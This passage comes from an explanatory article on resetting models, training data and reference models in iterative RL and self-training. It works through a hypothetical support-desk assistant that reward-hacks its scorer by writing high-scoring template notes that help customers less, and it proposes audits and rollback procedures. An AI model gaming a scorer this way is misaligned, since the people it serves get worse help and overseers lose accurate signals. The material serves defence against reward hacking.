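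Pooling may have helped partly because there were so few labels. The first round had 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Pooling four rounds takes the scorer past that point, whereas a company that starts with 100,000 comparisons would probably gain less. The advice to restart the model and keep the labels seems more likely to apply elsewhere than the size of the gains. One run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single A100 processor, so repeating the comparison with somewhat larger models wouldn't be very expensive.

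### Restarting the model but keeping the data

Some self-training methods, including STaR and ReST-EM, restart from the original model every round. In ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe in *Beyond Human Data*, the latest model generates 32 or 64 solutions to each problem, and a program removes the wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tune the original base model on at most 10 of the remaining solutions per problem.

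They compared restarting with continuing from the last round's model on APPS, a set of programming problems. Both methods did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training. Restarting therefore seems to limit how far a model specialises in its training tasks.

Restarting each round from the same weights doesn't stop anything carried in the data. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy reached 41.9% after three rounds, but only 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. Since the weights were reset each round, the advantage of the later rounds must have come from better solutions written by better models. A template note that passes the filter would carry over in the same way. Despite the restarts, a second round on APPS made the results worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Singh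 and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting to the 2,342 training problems.

Periodic resets in older reinforcement learning research also keep the data but address a different fault. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents can overfit to their earliest experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. In an extreme test, they updated a simulated walking robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, and the network had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

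In another test, they gave the data collected by a failing agent to an untrained copy of the same network, which learned quickly. The data were good enough, so the fault was in the network. They address this by re-initialising the last few layers at fixed intervals, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping all the stored experience. On a set of Atari games, this raised the average score from 0.380 to 0.478, excluding the best and worst quarters of runs. Performance recovered soon after each reset because the data were still there. Emptying the store as well was very harmful.

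The support desk has the opposite problem, because the fault is in its stored notes. If it followed this recipe and reset the weights but kept the data, template notes would be back at 15% of the pool a month later (second row of the table).

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, returns the model only part of the way to its initial state. It keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. At each reset, the model returns to that average, and the average returns to the initial model. Its developers reported higher reward with less drift for the same number of training steps on a small translation task, a film-review task and a technical chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Like interpolation, this keeps some of what the model has learned, but an average of the support desk's recent assistants would probably still write some template notes.

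### Resets that move the reference forward

In recent work on long reinforcement-learning runs, "reset" often means a *reference reset* instead. A KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from a fixed copy, the *reference model*. As training goes on, the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward and the model stops improving. A reference reset replaces the fixed copy with the current model, leaving the current model unchanged. The penalty drops to zero, and training can continue.

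NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls this a "hard reset", although only the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running statistics about past updates, goes back to an earlier trusted state. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles in a series of runs. When scores on a validation set fell or levelled off, the researchers reset the reference and the optimizer. The first run ended in instability and falling scores. Scores improved again in the second run, which used the same settings with a new reference. Most later resets coincided with other changes, such as new training data or a penalty for answers that never ended, so it's unclear how much those resets alone contributed. The validation set also included questions from the benchmarks in the final evaluation.

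In the preprint *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why a fixed reference can hold training back. In an example they construct, the original model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. Standard reinforcement learning then makes that answer extremely rare, even while the average reward rises, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement is too weak to protect the best answer. Taking small steps and updating the reference along the way avoids the problem. But the theory assumes that the reward is correct, so if a template note scores highest, more efficient training only makes the assistant produce template notes sooner.

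Moving the reference forward also strengthens selection, much as repeated rounds of picking do in Ferbach and colleagues' model. If each period of training reached its ideal result, $i$ periods with a fresh reference each time would have the same effect as one period with a KL penalty $1/i$ as strong. At the support desk, a second period would make template notes even more common.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the resets can help even when the scorer is faulty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reset the reference model at fixed intervals while training models to summarise Reddit posts, and used a gold model to judge the summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three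 models also improved, and the largest Qwen model stayed about the same. Weakening the fixed penalty instead didn't match these gains.

Their explanation is that late in each period the model settles in a region where small changes to its weights hardly affect the score, and where the scorer tends to be more accurate. They found that the scorer's errors fell as the score became less steep. On a broader set of instructions, though, resets changed the win rate by +0.5, −0.5 and −3.6 points for three model sizes, compared with an ordinary KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour regions where the score is flat but wrong. Template notes may be an example, since slightly rewording one would probably leave its score high.

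Resetting the reference therefore lets the model keep learning, but it can't replace a return to a trusted state. If the support desk reset its reference in month 3, the penalty would keep the assistant close to a model that follows the template a quarter of the time.

### A procedure for going back

None of these experiments tested a complete rollback of a model, its data and its scorer, so the following procedure is based mostly on reasoning from the example.

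1. Each month, save the assistant, memory, training pool, scorer and cut-off together as one numbered snapshot.
2. Record how every note entered the system, and store the rejected notes too.
3. Decide in advance which audit results will trigger a reset.
4. When one occurs, find the last snapshot from before the exploit spread.
5. Repair the scorer and test it before restarting.
6. Restore the weights, and rebuild the memory and training pool with the repaired scorer.
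7. Look for the exploit in each of the next few rounds.

The company has to save the parts together because it has tested them together. If it restored January's assistant with April's cut-off and scorer, it would be running a combination nobody had tried.

The record for a note from month 2 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written by | Assistant 2, trained on the notes kept in month 1 |
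| Notes retrieved while writing | Numbers 862 and 3310 from month 1 |
| Admitted by | Scorer 1, with a score of 5.0 and a cut-off of 2.3 |
| Used in | The training of assistant 3, and the memory |
| Engineer's test | None |

The company can use such records to list every note that scorer 1 admitted, every assistant that trained on those notes and every later note that drew on them. It might have to discard everything if it hadn't kept the records.

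Storing the rejected notes saves even more. Over three months, the assistant wrote 3,100 template notes and 26,900 ordinary ones. If the repaired scorer scores all 30,000 and keeps the top tenth, the new training pool has 3,000 notes, only about 10 of which follow the template. It has more than twice as many ordinary notes as the old kept sets did. Engineers should still test a sample, because notes from the later assistants could have other faults that nobody has noticed.

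The company can use the same trigger for a reset as for stopping the loop, which is an audit that finds two or more kept notes with the same exploit. The proxy score can't serve as a trigger, because it keeps rising as template notes become more common. What the company resets depends on whether it has already trained an assistant on notes with the exploit. If the first month's audit finds them before training, the assistant has learned nothing from them, and it is enough to repair the scorer and select again from the same pool. If an assistant has trained on them, the company should also restore the weights.

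The right restore point is the last snapshot from before the exploit spread, which may be much earlier than the last one before anybody noticed. To test a snapshot, the company can have that saved assistant write 1,000 notes on a fixed set of old cases and use a program to count those that follow the template. The first three assistants would write about 10, 50 and 250. If the exploit has become steadily more common, the company can search 12 monthly snapshots in at most four tests by testing the middle one and then halving the remaining range. Even the original assistant writes about 10 template notes in 1,000, so no snapshot is completely clean, and the company has to fix the scorer before restarting the loop.

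By the earlier growth calculation, the exploit shrinks only if the repaired scorer rejects more than 80% of template notes, assuming half anchor data and a 10% cut-off. If the scorer rejects 14 in a row that it hasn't trained on, the company can be 95% confident that the rejection rate is above 80%. The company has thousands of template notes to test with, so it should demand a much lower error rate than 20%. The test should also include reworded notes, because a scorer that has only learned to mark down the words "root cause confirmed" would still admit a note that opens with "fault verified".

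After the restart, the ordinary monthly audit can show whether the repair worked. If the repair had failed completely, a tenth of the first kept set would again be template notes, and the usual sample would very probably include some. A partial failure takes longer to detect, so engineers should keep checking for the exploit and for notes that fail in a similar way over at least three more rounds.

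Restoring the assistant that customers use is relatively quick. OpenAI took about 24 hours to bring back the earlier version of GPT-4o. Finding the cause and repairing the scorer usually takes longer, and a company shouldn't resume training until it has done both.

### Scheduled and triggered resets

A company can reset on a fixed schedule or wait for evidence of a fault. A schedule limits the damage from undetected exploits, but it discards good learning along with bad. Waiting for evidence avoids discarding learning without a reason, but it depends on the audit finding the fault.

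Suppose ordinary notes work 50% of the time at first and each training round raises that rate by 2 percentage points, while template notes still work 20% of the time. The percentages below are the share of the assistant's new notes that work.

| Policy | Average over six months | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Never reset | 44% | 40% |
| Reset the weights and kept notes every three months | 49% | 46% |
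| Reset the weights and kept notes every two months | 50% | 50% |
| Start again after month 3 with a repaired scorer | 50% | 54% |
| Repair the scorer after the first audit, before any training | 55% | 60% |

Resetting every two months avoids the collapse without anyone having to find the template notes. But it prevents almost all progress, since an assistant that never trained would write notes that work 49.7% of the time. Even with a faultless scorer, this schedule would hold the average at 51% instead of 55%. The triggered reset in month 3 does no better on average over the six months, because of the damage before it and the learning lost afterwards. By month 6, however, the assistant is ahead and still improving.

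These figures assume that a reset assistant must relearn everything one round at a time. It can catch up much faster by training in a single round on the notes that the repaired scorer has selected from earlier months. The mathematics results in *Beyond Human Data* suggest that one large round can get most of the benefit of three. But if the only good notes about a new product came from a recent assistant and the company throws them away, the company has to wait for new cases.

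The cost of a schedule therefore depends mostly on whether the data survive. Restarting only the weights is inexpensive for the support desk, which fine-tunes on a few thousand notes, and the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and Singh and colleagues support doing so in every round. Each month, the company could train the original assistant on its anchor data and all stored notes that pass the current scorer. It would reset the training pool and repair the scorer only when an audit finds a fault, and could do a full rebuild once a year to catch faults the audits missed. For a developer whose training run takes months, restarting the weights every round would cost far more, so triggered resets with frequent snapshots are more practical.
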